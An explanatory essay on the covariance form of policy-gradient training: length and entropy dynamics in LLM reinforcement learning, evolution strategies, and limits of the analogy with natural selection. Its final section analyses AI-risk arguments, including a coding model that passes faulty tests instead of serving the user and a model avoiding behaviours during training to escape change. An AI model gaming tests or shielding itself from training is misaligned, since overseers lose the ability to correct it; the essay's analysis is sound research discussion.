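The covariance form can predict how the mean of any property of the actions, such as their length, changes. If the policy can change every probability freely, a small natural-gradient step moves the mean at a rate equal to the property's covariance with reward. Under the ordinary gradient, the rate also depends on the actions' probabilities and on how the actions share parameters, so its sign can differ from the covariance's.

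### From reward to any property

Let z(a) be a number that describes action a and doesn't depend on the parameters. A small natural-gradient step of size α multiplies each probability by about 1 + α(r(a) − E[R]), so the mean of z changes by

ΔE[z] ≈ α Σ π(a) (r(a) − E[R]) z(a) = α Cov(R, z)

This is Price's selection term. For a fixed property such as length, the transmission term is zero.

Under the ordinary gradient, the change is about α times the neural tangent covariance of E[z] and E[R], the dot product of their gradients. Both gradients are covariances with the score s, so

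ΔE[z] ≈ α Cov(z, s) · Cov(R, s)

For a softmax with one logit per action, the first-order change in the expected value of z equals α times the covariance between z(a) and π(a)(r(a) − E[R]), so the advantages of rare actions count for less.

Suppose the actions A, B and C are answers of 100, 300 and 200 tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 4. The covariance between length and reward is 48, so the mean length rises by 48 tokens per unit of step size under the natural gradient. Under the ordinary gradient it rises by 21. If the lengths were 200, 700 and 100, the mean would fall by 27 under the natural gradient but rise by 13 under the ordinary one. The signs differ because the natural gradient moves most of A's lost probability to C, the shortest answer, while the ordinary gradient moves almost a third of it to B, the longest.

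### Correlated response and answer length

Breeders have long known that selecting for one trait changes others, which they call a correlated response. Cattle that are heavy at one year tend to have been heavy at birth, so breeding from the heaviest yearlings also raises birth weight. The formula is the breeder's formula from before, with the breeding value g of the second trait in place of the first:

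correlated response = i × Cov(x, g) / σ_x

where x is still the record on which the breeder selects. With the earlier intensity of 1.755 and accuracy of 0.6, a genetic correlation of 0.5 between the two weights and a genetic standard deviation of 2 kg for birth weight, calves would be about 1 kg heavier at birth after one generation.

A trait's covariance with fitness doesn't show whether the trait itself helps. In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed a multiple regression of relative fitness on several traits, which estimates the effect of each trait with the others held fixed. The same method works for a model's answers. Suppose a model checks its working in half of its answers. Checked answers are right 80% of the time and unchecked ones 40%, whatever their length. Four fifths of the checked answers and one fifth of the unchecked ones have 1,000 tokens, and the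 rest have 500. The covariance between length and reward is then 30, so the natural gradient initially lengthens answers by an average of 30 tokens per unit of step size. A regression of reward on both properties gives checking a coefficient of 0.4 and length a coefficient of zero, because length is associated with reward only through its association with checking.

Length can also change without any covariance with reward, if actions share parameters. In the three-action example, lengths of 200, 900 and 150 tokens have zero covariance with the rewards. The changes in mean length per unit of step size are:

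| | Separate logit for each action | B and C share a parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0 | 180 |
| Ordinary gradient | 28.5 | 45 |

With a shared parameter, C's high reward also raises the probability of B, which is long. Similarly, in breeding, selecting for one trait can change another that the same gene affects. The natural gradient then changes the mean length at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and the part of length that a linear regression on the score explains. Language models use the same parameters for all their answers, so a near-zero covariance between length and reward doesn't guarantee that the mean length will stay the same.

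Some training methods affect length indirectly by changing the reward or advantage for something else. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term to the advantage that favours tokens chosen under high uncertainty, which encourages longer chains of reasoning. Words that connect steps, such as "because" and "however", tend to occur where the model is uncertain, as do passages in which it checks itself. *PEAR* (2025) uses a reward based on the same kind of uncertainty to control length without setting a token limit. Both results are consistent with a correlated response, but neither separates it from the effect of shared parameters. Answers can also grow longer for a more direct reason, such as GRPO's division by answer length.

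### Entropy as a property of the policy

The best-studied case takes the log-probability of an action as the property. Its mean, with the sign reversed, is the policy's entropy:

H = −E[log π(a)]

Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Unlike length, log-probability changes as the policy changes, so Price's transmission term isn't zero. If π′ is the policy after a step and w = π′/π, the exact change is

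ΔH = −Cov(w, log π) − KL(π′‖π)

The second term is the transmission term with its sign reversed. It shrinks with the square of the step size, because the average change in log-probability is the average score times the parameter change, and the average score is zero. For small steps that leaves:

- Natural gradient: ΔH ≈ −α Cov(log π, r)
- Ordinary gradient, softmax with one logit per action: ΔH ≈ −α Cov(log π, π(a)(r(a) − E[R]))

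Cui, Zhang and colleagues give both formulas in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) and credit the first to earlier work by Jiacai Liu. Roughly, entropy falls when likely actions get more reward than unlikely ones, and rises when unlikely actions get more.

In the three-action example, the best action is the rarest. Entropy starts at 1.03 and initially rises by 0.40 per unit of step size under the natural gradient and by 0.13 under the ordinary one. A natural-gradient step of 0.1 raises it by 0.035, with the selection term contributing 0.042 and the KL term −0.007. If training proceeds in tiny natural-gradient steps, entropy peaks at 1.09 after a total step size of about 0.29, when A and C are almost equally likely, and then falls towards zero as C's probability approaches 1. If the rewards were 4, 2 and 1, so that the most common action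 was the best, entropy would fall from the start, by 0.45 per unit of step size under the natural gradient and 0.16 under the ordinary one.

Language models usually resemble that second case. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without trying to preserve entropy. Entropy fell sharply in every run. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. In a separate run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and it was larger on easier prompts, where the model's likely answers were more often right.

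### Which tokens raise entropy?

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out the effect of a single token. If a token has probability p in a context where the next-token entropy is H, raising its logit by a small amount ε changes the entropy by about

−ε p (H + log p)

This is positive when p is below exp(−H). In the three-action example, the threshold is 0.36, so raising the logit of B or C increases entropy and raising the logit of A reduces it.

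A policy-gradient update on a sampled token also changes the other logits. Writing S for p(H + log p), the change in entropy becomes

−α × advantage × (S − E[S])

*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also splits the effect into the advantage and a factor S that doesn't depend on it. Like the score, S averages zero over tokens that the policy samples. The expected change is therefore −α times the covariance between advantage and S, which again gives 0.13 in the example. This form is more practical than the formula of Cui and colleagues, which, as Wang, Xie and colleagues point out, requires the advantages of tokens that the model never sampled. Most training methods cannot easily estimate those advantages.

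Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, describe the four possible cases:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the signs by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on selected tokens. In right answers, training only on tokens with positive S lowered entropy, and training only on those with negative S raised it. The effects were reversed in wrong answers. Because the researchers controlled which tokens were used for training, this is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation between two curves.

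Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, instead attribute the loss of entropy to tokens with positive advantages. They argue that likely tokens are sampled more often, so positive advantages make them even likelier. In their experiments, training only on non-negative advantages left Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy of 0.015, compared with 0.88 for training only on non-positive ones. But frequency alone can't explain this, at least for small on-policy steps. If every token had the same positive advantage, rarer tokens would be sampled less often but pushed up more each time, and the expected change in entropy would be zero. The advantage also has to covary with probability, as it would if right answers contained likelier tokens. Jin and colleagues found that the untrained model generally gave right answers higher probabilities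 than wrong ones.

Clipping affects entropy too. *BAPO* (2025) notes that only the tokens that escape clipping contribute to the covariance. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit lowers it. Consistent with this, Jin and colleagues found that raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 gave a final entropy of 0.54 instead of 0.018, because more of the rare tokens in correct answers could gain probability. A prediction based only on rewards and probabilities would miss the effect of clipping.

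### Does the formula predict entropy during training?

Cui and colleagues compared the covariance with the fall in entropy while training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as one action. The two curves had similar shapes, but the paper gives no measure of how closely they agreed.

Later tests seem to conflict. In 2025, Jin and colleagues recorded both of the covariances in the formulas above, using the advantages of sampled tokens, in five training settings. The covariances generally had small rank correlations with the change in entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared a covariance prediction with the change in entropy between successive checkpoints of 11 training runs. The prediction had the right sign in 42 of 44 cases and an R² of 0.937.

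The two tests almost certainly measured different things. The formula that Yu and colleagues tested is

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, change in logit)

They don't say explicitly where the logit changes came from, but they call the analysis "finite-difference" and say the covariance covers the full vocabulary, which implies that they compared the logits of the two checkpoints. Their predictions also matched the size of the changes, with a slope of 0.993. An estimate from advantages would be unlikely to match it without correcting for the step size and the optimizer.

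So the 2026 test confirms that a change in logits has the expected effect on entropy, whatever caused the change. It doesn't check whether advantages predict the change in logits, a relationship the 2025 test found to be weak. Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimizer is the cause. The theory assumes that each update is proportional to the gradient, but they trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update separately.

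Hao and colleagues found that mixing different contexts is another likely cause. The formula uses the covariance among the possible next tokens in one context. A batch usually contains only one sampled token from any given context deep in an answer, so a covariance over sampled tokens has to combine many contexts. This would do no harm for the score, whose mean is zero in every context, but the mean log-probability differs between contexts. Suppose the model is certain of the next token, as it may be halfway through a common word. In a right answer, that token has a high log-probability and a positive advantage, so it adds to the combined covariance, even though raising its logit can't reduce the entropy, which is already zero.

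During standard GRPO training of three models, Hao and colleagues compared the combined covariance with an estimate that uses the entropy of each token's own context.

| Test | Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with the change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Advantages, contexts combined | Generally small |
| Hao and colleagues | Advantages, contexts combined | 0.04 to 0.08 |
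| Hao and colleagues | Advantages, each context separately | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Yu and colleagues | Logit changes | 0.986 |

The third row suggests that mixing contexts matters more than the optimizer, because that estimate also uses advantages and ignores any rescaling by the optimizer. The comparison isn't exact, since Hao and colleagues predicted entropy for individual contexts, while Jin and colleagues predicted it for the whole model. Advantages therefore seem to predict entropy moderately well when the calculation keeps contexts separate.

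The choice of gradient may also affect how entropy changes. For rewards of 3, 7 and 0 in the three-action example, entropy falls by 0.14 per unit of step size under the natural gradient but rises by 0.02 under the ordinary one. Language models are rarely trained with the natural gradient, yet methods for controlling entropy often use its simpler formula for the change in entropy.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

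Cui and colleagues used that formula to decide which tokens to restrain. They scored each sampled token by

(log-probability − batch mean) × (advantage − batch mean)

The average of these scores is the combined covariance. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.654. Cui and colleagues concluded that a few extreme tokens dominate the loss of entropy.

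The 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance account for much of the net value but little of the total positive and negative covariance. The top half of the tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146, and the two nearly cancel. The top 0.02% contribute about 0.0011 to the overall average, which is roughly 40% of the net value but only 1.5% of the top half's contribution. Restraining these few tokens can therefore change the net value substantially, even though most of the covariance comes from other tokens.

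The negative scores can be just as extreme. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported values of 11.52 and −13.62 for the most extreme 0.01% at each end. Yu and colleagues found that the concentration depends on whether the answer is right. Across trained models, the tokens at or above the 99th percentile accounted for 5–18% of the positive covariance in right answers and 70–99% in wrong ones. For one method, ties made this group of tokens much larger than 1%.

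Clip-Cov ignores the gradient from a random selection of high-scoring tokens, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens. KL-Cov keeps their gradients but penalizes changes in the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens, 0.2% of the total for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion one. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
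| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Both methods kept entropy well above GRPO's and also produced longer answers, although neither targets length. A conventional entropy bonus was harder to use. Small bonuses had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and an intermediate one stabilized entropy but did not improve on the other methods.

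Wang, Liu and colleagues reduce the weight of tokens with very high or very low scores instead of selecting a fixed share of tokens. With their method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 55.3 over five benchmarks, compared with 53.6 for Clip-Cov and 52.6 for GRPO. However, 2.0 of the 2.7 points gained over GRPO came from AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which their method solved four more than GRPO. Jang, Lee and Kim, in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, also attribute the loss of entropy to a small number of decision points, but they restrain about 5% of tokens, far more than Clip-Cov does.

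Jin and colleagues tested whether tokens need to be chosen by covariance. As a control, they ignored the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov but picked them at random from those with positive advantages. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Final entropy | Accuracy on one attempt | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
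| Random selection | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |

Choosing by covariance preserved more entropy and did better over many attempts. It made no difference to accuracy on a single attempt, where neither method beat GRPO.

### Does entropy track accuracy?

Cui and colleagues found that, without any intervention, validation performance closely followed the curve

performance = −a exp(H) + b

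where a and b depend on the model and the training data. The curve implies that training exchanges entropy for performance and reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy runs out. From the first 36 training steps, they predicted the final performance of Qwen2.5 models with an average error of 0.5 percentage points on mathematics and 1.9 on code.

The relationship between entropy and performance does not reliably hold when developers control entropy. Cui and colleagues themselves saw no relationship between performance and the entropy their methods produced. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition still rose and ended higher than with ordinary GRPO. Across their training methods, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

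Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training but raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 49% to 61% for one model size and from 36% to 71% for the other. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy and one of the lowest entropies. Each method had only one run per model size, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but the results give no sign that higher entropy is better in general.

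Part of the reason is that total entropy combines uncertainty of different kinds. For pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of p, Yu and colleagues split the entropy of whole answers into

H(answer) = H(right or wrong) + p H(answer, if right) + (1 − p) H(answer, if wrong)

Suppose a problem has one right answer and 1,000 equally likely wrong ones. Raising the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces entropy from 4.15 to 1.02, and only wrong answers become less likely. But if a problem has several good solutions, entropy can also fall because the model stops using all but one of them. The covariance predicts a fall in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

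Yu and colleagues therefore also measured how many distinct solution strategies remained after training. The trained models kept between 84% and nearly 100% of the original variety. Models that kept more variety tended to solve more problems at least once in 64 attempts, although this pattern is based on only five or six models of each size.

One of their runs also shows that a property outside the reward can change abruptly. Under Clip-Cov, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown to the maximum length, and the share that stated a final answer in the required form fell from 95% to 1%. Almost every answer then failed, so rewards did not vary within most groups, which left little training signal for the model to recover.

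## Does the covariance form show that reinforcement learning works like natural selection?

The covariance form does not show that reinforcement learning works like natural selection. It does show that differences in reward drive REINFORCE much as differences in fitness drive selection, but processes with very different mechanisms can share that form.

The covariance form does not by itself show that reinforcement learning works like natural selection. Selection changes a population's mean trait by the covariance between fitness and the trait, and REINFORCE changes a policy's parameters by the covariance between reward and score, but processes that obey the same equation need not share a mechanism. Some arguments that apply lessons about evolved creatures to trained models assume that they do. For example, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people mostly want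 things like food, sex and status, and many of them use contraception. One might infer that a model trained for reward would likewise end up with a goal other than reward, but the shared equation is not enough to support that inference.

### Is the Price equation empty?

Price's equation cannot support that assumption, because it is true of any change whatever. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* notes that it applies to any characteristic that classifies two sets of entities separated in time or space. The sets need no biological connection. Take the four plants with heights of 8, 9, 10 and 11 centimetres, and eight unrelated plants from another garden with a mean height of 12. Now pretend that each of the eight is the offspring of one of the four:

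| Offspring assigned to the four plants | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in mean height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4 | 0.625 | 1.875 | 2.5 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | −0.625 | 3.125 | 2.5 |

The equation holds in every row, although no selection took place.

Van Veelen, García, Sabelis and Egas made this kind of objection in a 2012 paper, *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, which contrasts the Price equation with models and statistics. The Price equation is an identity. Unlike a model, it includes no assumptions about what determines fitness that could be wrong, and unlike a statistical test, it can't be used to assess whether a pattern could be due to chance.

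The equation also gives only the mean of the next population, not the population itself, even when the whole present population is known. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) calls this limitation well known. Calculating the next covariance requires the next population, so the equation cannot be applied twice in a row without further assumptions.

According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price himself told Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from properties of the population. For the four plants, doubling the variance in height and halving the rise in relative fitness per centimetre would leave the selection term unchanged.

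Defenders of the equation generally accept that it is an identity but deny that this makes it useless. Gardner argues that it is valuable mainly as a general theory of selection, not as a predictor. Biologists can derive Robertson's covariance result, the breeder's formula and Fisher's theorem from it, which makes it easier to see what extra assumptions each one needs.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, goes further and traces the equation to the product rule for finite differences:

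Δ(bx) = b Δx + x′ Δb

where x′ is the new value of x. Economists use the same rule to study pay gaps. Suppose one group averages 14 years of education and earns $2 an hour for each year, while another averages 12 years and earns $1.50 for each. Mean pay is $28 in the first group and $18 in the second. The rule attributes 2 × 2 = $4 of the gap to education and 12 × 0.5 = $6 to the lower pay for each year of it. Using the other group as the reference gives $3 and $7 instead. Frank accepts that the split is pure algebra. Causes enter only when someone interprets the coefficients as effects and chooses what to hold fixed.

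That is a good reason to use the equation to organize theories, but it weakens the inference that reinforcement learning works like natural selection. Pay gaps obey the same algebra as evolution, and this doesn't show that labour markets work by natural selection.

### What the REINFORCE identity adds

The REINFORCE identity has more content than Price's equation because it can fail, for example when the actions come from a different policy or when a parameter changes which actions are possible. Price's equation holds for every population, since it defines fitness by the change that actually occurred.

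In training, the program computes the score from the model and the covariance produces the average update, whereas Price's covariance describes a change that has already happened. The new parameters determine the whole new policy, so anyone who knows the rewards can also calculate the next expected update.

This extra content comes from knowing exactly how the parameters determine the probabilities, not from biology. That is one of several differences that are not visible in the shared form.

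*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* lists three requirements for evolution: entities that replicate, variation among them, and selection. Business corporations don't meet the first requirement, according to the paper. They vary, and some go bankrupt, but a successful one cannot copy itself. The actions sampled in reinforcement learning don't replicate either. Once the program has used a sampled answer to compute the update, it can discard that answer, and it samples the next one from the parameters.

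REINFORCE updates a single parameter vector throughout training, so a harmful update changes the only policy there is, and every later answer comes from the changed version. In a population under natural selection, a lineage with a harmful mutation can die out while the others survive.

The third difference is how credit reaches the parameters. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a program by Andrej Karpathy that learned the video game Pong. Suppose it plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12. REINFORCE encourages all 2,400 decisions in the games it won and discourages the other 17,600, including many good ones. This is about as crude as natural selection, in which an organism's genes survive or perish together. But REINFORCE uses the exact derivative of each decision's log-probability with respect to every parameter, so a parameter that had no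 influence on a decision gets no update from it, whereas a gene with no effect can still spread if it sits next to a useful one.

Frank sees a closer parallel, and describes natural selection as implicitly passing reproductive success back to genes through a calculation like the chain rule. A gene's change in frequency is its covariance with relative fitness. But a useless gene that sits next to a beneficial one also covaries with fitness, even though the derivative of fitness with respect to the useless gene is zero.

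### Evolution strategies

Some training methods resemble selection much more closely. An evolution strategy (ES) makes N copies of a model, adds random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original towards the copies that did well:

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise vector for copy i, whose parameters are θ + σεᵢ, and Zᵢ is that copy's reward after subtracting the population mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The sum is a sample covariance between normalized reward and noise.

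Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 10, and four copies have values of 8, 9, 11 and 12. If they score 1, 1, 2 and 4, the covariance between score and parameter is 1.75. Dividing by the mean score of 2 gives Price's selection term, 0.875, which is how far the mean parameter would move if the copies reproduced in proportion to their scores. Evolution strategies (ES) moves the parameter in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the step size.

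In evolution strategies (ES), the trait is the parameter vector, which exists before anyone measures its fitness, just as a plant's height does. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives the update as REINFORCE does, treating the choice of a parameter vector as the action. The score of that choice is the noise divided by σ, so the update doesn't require differentiating the network. ES still lacks lineages, because the program discards the copies after each update and scatters new ones around the new centre.

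Many researchers had assumed that this could not work with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on whole language models with only 30 copies and reported much better results than GRPO on the number puzzle Countdown. Sarkar and colleagues then made the copies cheaper by building the noise for each weight matrix from two much thinner matrices. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, and Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, ran further comparisons. The table gives accuracy on Countdown:

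| Study | Model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7 1.5B | 35% | 23% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |

For Llama, the first two studies report similar results for ES but very different results for GRPO, so the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found for ES probably owes a lot to how they ran GRPO. Across Abdi and colleagues' four tasks, GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points. ES clearly works, but the evidence doesn't show that it is generally better than GRPO.

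Later work has improved ES with a leave-one-out baseline, a technique from REINFORCE. The version by Sarkar and colleagues tests each noise matrix twice, once added and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, test each matrix once and use the mean score of the other copies as the baseline. With equal training time, their version did significantly better in 11 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none. For models with 14 billion parameters, the gain was 7.9 points on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems.

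ES also suits rewards that depend on several answers at once, because it scores each copy of the model as a whole. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to train a model on the relationship between its direct answer and a second answer about what it knows.

### Noise in parameters that don't matter

Giving up the derivative makes each update extremely noisy. Kaya and Hashemi derive a formula for this error when rewards vary linearly with the parameters. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix and 30 noise matrices, the estimate's expected squared error is about 560,000 times the squared length of the true gradient. Learning is still possible because nearly all of this error lies in directions that hardly affect the reward.

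The parameters move in those directions anyway. If the reward doesn't depend on a parameter, each ES update shifts that parameter by a random amount with variance α²/N. Over T steps and d such parameters, the expected squared distance is

α² T d / N

Hoy and colleagues trained a model with about 4 billion parameters on Countdown, using 30 copies, 100 steps and a step size of 0.00075. For these settings, the formula predicts that the parameters will move a distance of 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. GRPO reached similar accuracy but moved the parameters a distance of only 1.0. The two parameter changes were nearly at right angles to each other.

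Sampling noise moves the parameters in REINFORCE, which resembles genetic drift in genes that have no effect on fitness. But the noise moves the parameters only in directions that change the probability of the sampled actions.

The drift can make a model worse at other tasks. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. They tested forgetting with only one model and one earlier skill, but the result fits the random-walk explanation, since a parameter that doesn't matter for Countdown may matter for another task.

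### When does natural selection follow a gradient?

The AI safety researcher Oly Sourbut approached the comparison from the other side and asked when natural selection amounts to gradient ascent with noise. Sourbut's simplest model has six conditions:

- The fitness function never changes.
- A genome is a fixed number of continuous values.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
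- One parent leaves a perfect copy and a mutant, and only one of them survives. The mutant's chance rises with its fitness advantage.
- Lineages never exchange genes.

Under these conditions, the average surviving mutation points along the gradient of fitness. For example, a genome with two values can be drawn as a point on a map where fitness rises only towards the east. A mutation moves the point 0.1 units north, south, east or west with equal probability. An eastward mutant survives with probability 0.6, a westward one with probability 0.4, and the others with probability 0.5. The average movement is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4)/4 = 0.005 to the east, since the north and south movements cancel. This average is also a covariance, between survival and the mutation.

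Sourbut also sketched a version with a large population that exchanges genes. It still requires a fixed fitness function and tiny mutations, and every mutation must eventually either spread to the whole population or disappear. Sourbut acknowledged that none of these conditions fully holds in nature. For instance, fitness often depends on what other organisms do, which makes selection more like training a program against copies of itself.

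Critics objected that this is not a full equivalence. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the choice of training examples. If every example's gradient moves two parameters together, so does every update. But in Sourbut's model, mutations change the parameters independently. Step sizes also follow a different rule.

A deeper objection is that in a model where directions differ only in fitness and steps are vanishingly small, the average step can only be along the fitness gradient. Almost any method that compares nearby points would also move along the gradient on average, so this result shows little about natural selection in particular.

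Experiments with ES suggest that the difference in noise matters for which parameters training will produce. ES has the same kind of independent noise as the mutations in Sourbut's model, and it moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO did for similar accuracy. Sourbut conceded that the noise differs but considered this a minor detail for most purposes.

### Is evolution a guide to AI risk?

People who worry about advanced AI often cite evolution as a warning that selecting for a result does not necessarily produce creatures that want it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the common summary that organisms are "adaptation-executers", not fitness-maximizers. They carry out behaviours that helped their ancestors reproduce, even where those behaviours no longer help. A model could likewise learn habits or goals that earned reward in training but produce different results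 in new situations.

The covariance form supports part of this argument, because reward affects the expected update only through differences among the actions that the policy samples. Suppose one coding model tries to do what the user wants, while another tries to pass the tests. If the tests are accurate on every training problem, the two may write the same programs and earn the same reward, so reward does not favor either. They differ only where a test is faulty, and there the second model earns more. This reasoning depends on graders scoring outputs, not on anything from biology. Human evolution adds an actual case in which goals diverged from what was selected for.

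How much that case shows depends on which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of training. Natural selection acts on genomes, and a genome builds a brain that then learns for decades. In this respect a genome is more like the settings of a training program, including its rewards, than like a trained policy. Critics of the evolutionary argument can therefore argue that a trained model is more like a brain learning from its own rewards than like a species shaped by selection.

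*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a DeepMind system for a capture-the-flag video game that combined the two levels. Each of 30 agents used reinforcement learning to learn from its own internal rewards for events during play. A slower process removed agents that lost matches and replaced them with copies of better agents, mutating the copies' internal rewards. REINFORCE corresponds to the reinforcement learning within each agent, but only the slower process involved copying and inheritance.

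This objection removes one reason to expect the same failure in trained models as in humans, but it doesn't show that the models will have the intended goals. Sourbut takes the middle position that natural selection is a reasonable starting point for general expectations, but that specific evidence about trained models should easily outweigh it.

A second argument from evolution concerns parts of a system that work against the whole. Normally, each of a parent's two versions of a gene enters half of the parent's eggs or sperm. Some genes raise their odds of being passed on. In mice, one cluster of genes does this by damaging sperm that lack it, so it can spread even while it makes the animals less fertile. Some people fear that part of an AI model could similarly keep training from changing it.

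The formal comparison counts against the analogy here. In Price's equation for genes, this kind of cheating appears in the transmission term, which the REINFORCE identity lacks. Parameters don't compete for copies, because every parameter is present in the next version of the model. For the same reason, training has no obvious counterpart to recombination, which shuffles genes between generations and makes it harder for groups of genes to benefit in ways that harm the organism.

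The covariance form does allow another kind of protection from training, because a policy generates its own training data and reward cannot reinforce an action that the policy never samples. If a model consistently avoided some behaviour during training, the reward for that behaviour would have no direct effect, although changes to shared parameters could still alter the behaviour. The formula shows that this is possible, but not whether a model would learn to do it.

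The covariance form also does not determine what goals a trained model ends up with. The policy need not receive the reward as an input or represent it internally, although a capable model might learn to predict and pursue it. Whether it does depends on the model's starting point, the training situations and how its parameters are shared.

The comparison of ES and GRPO gives a modest example of how training on the same reward can have different effects on abilities the reward doesn't measure. Hoy and colleagues trained the same model with each method on four tasks in turn, then tested its general knowledge on the MMLU benchmark, which was not part of training. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On an instruction-following test, the score rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 points under GRPO.
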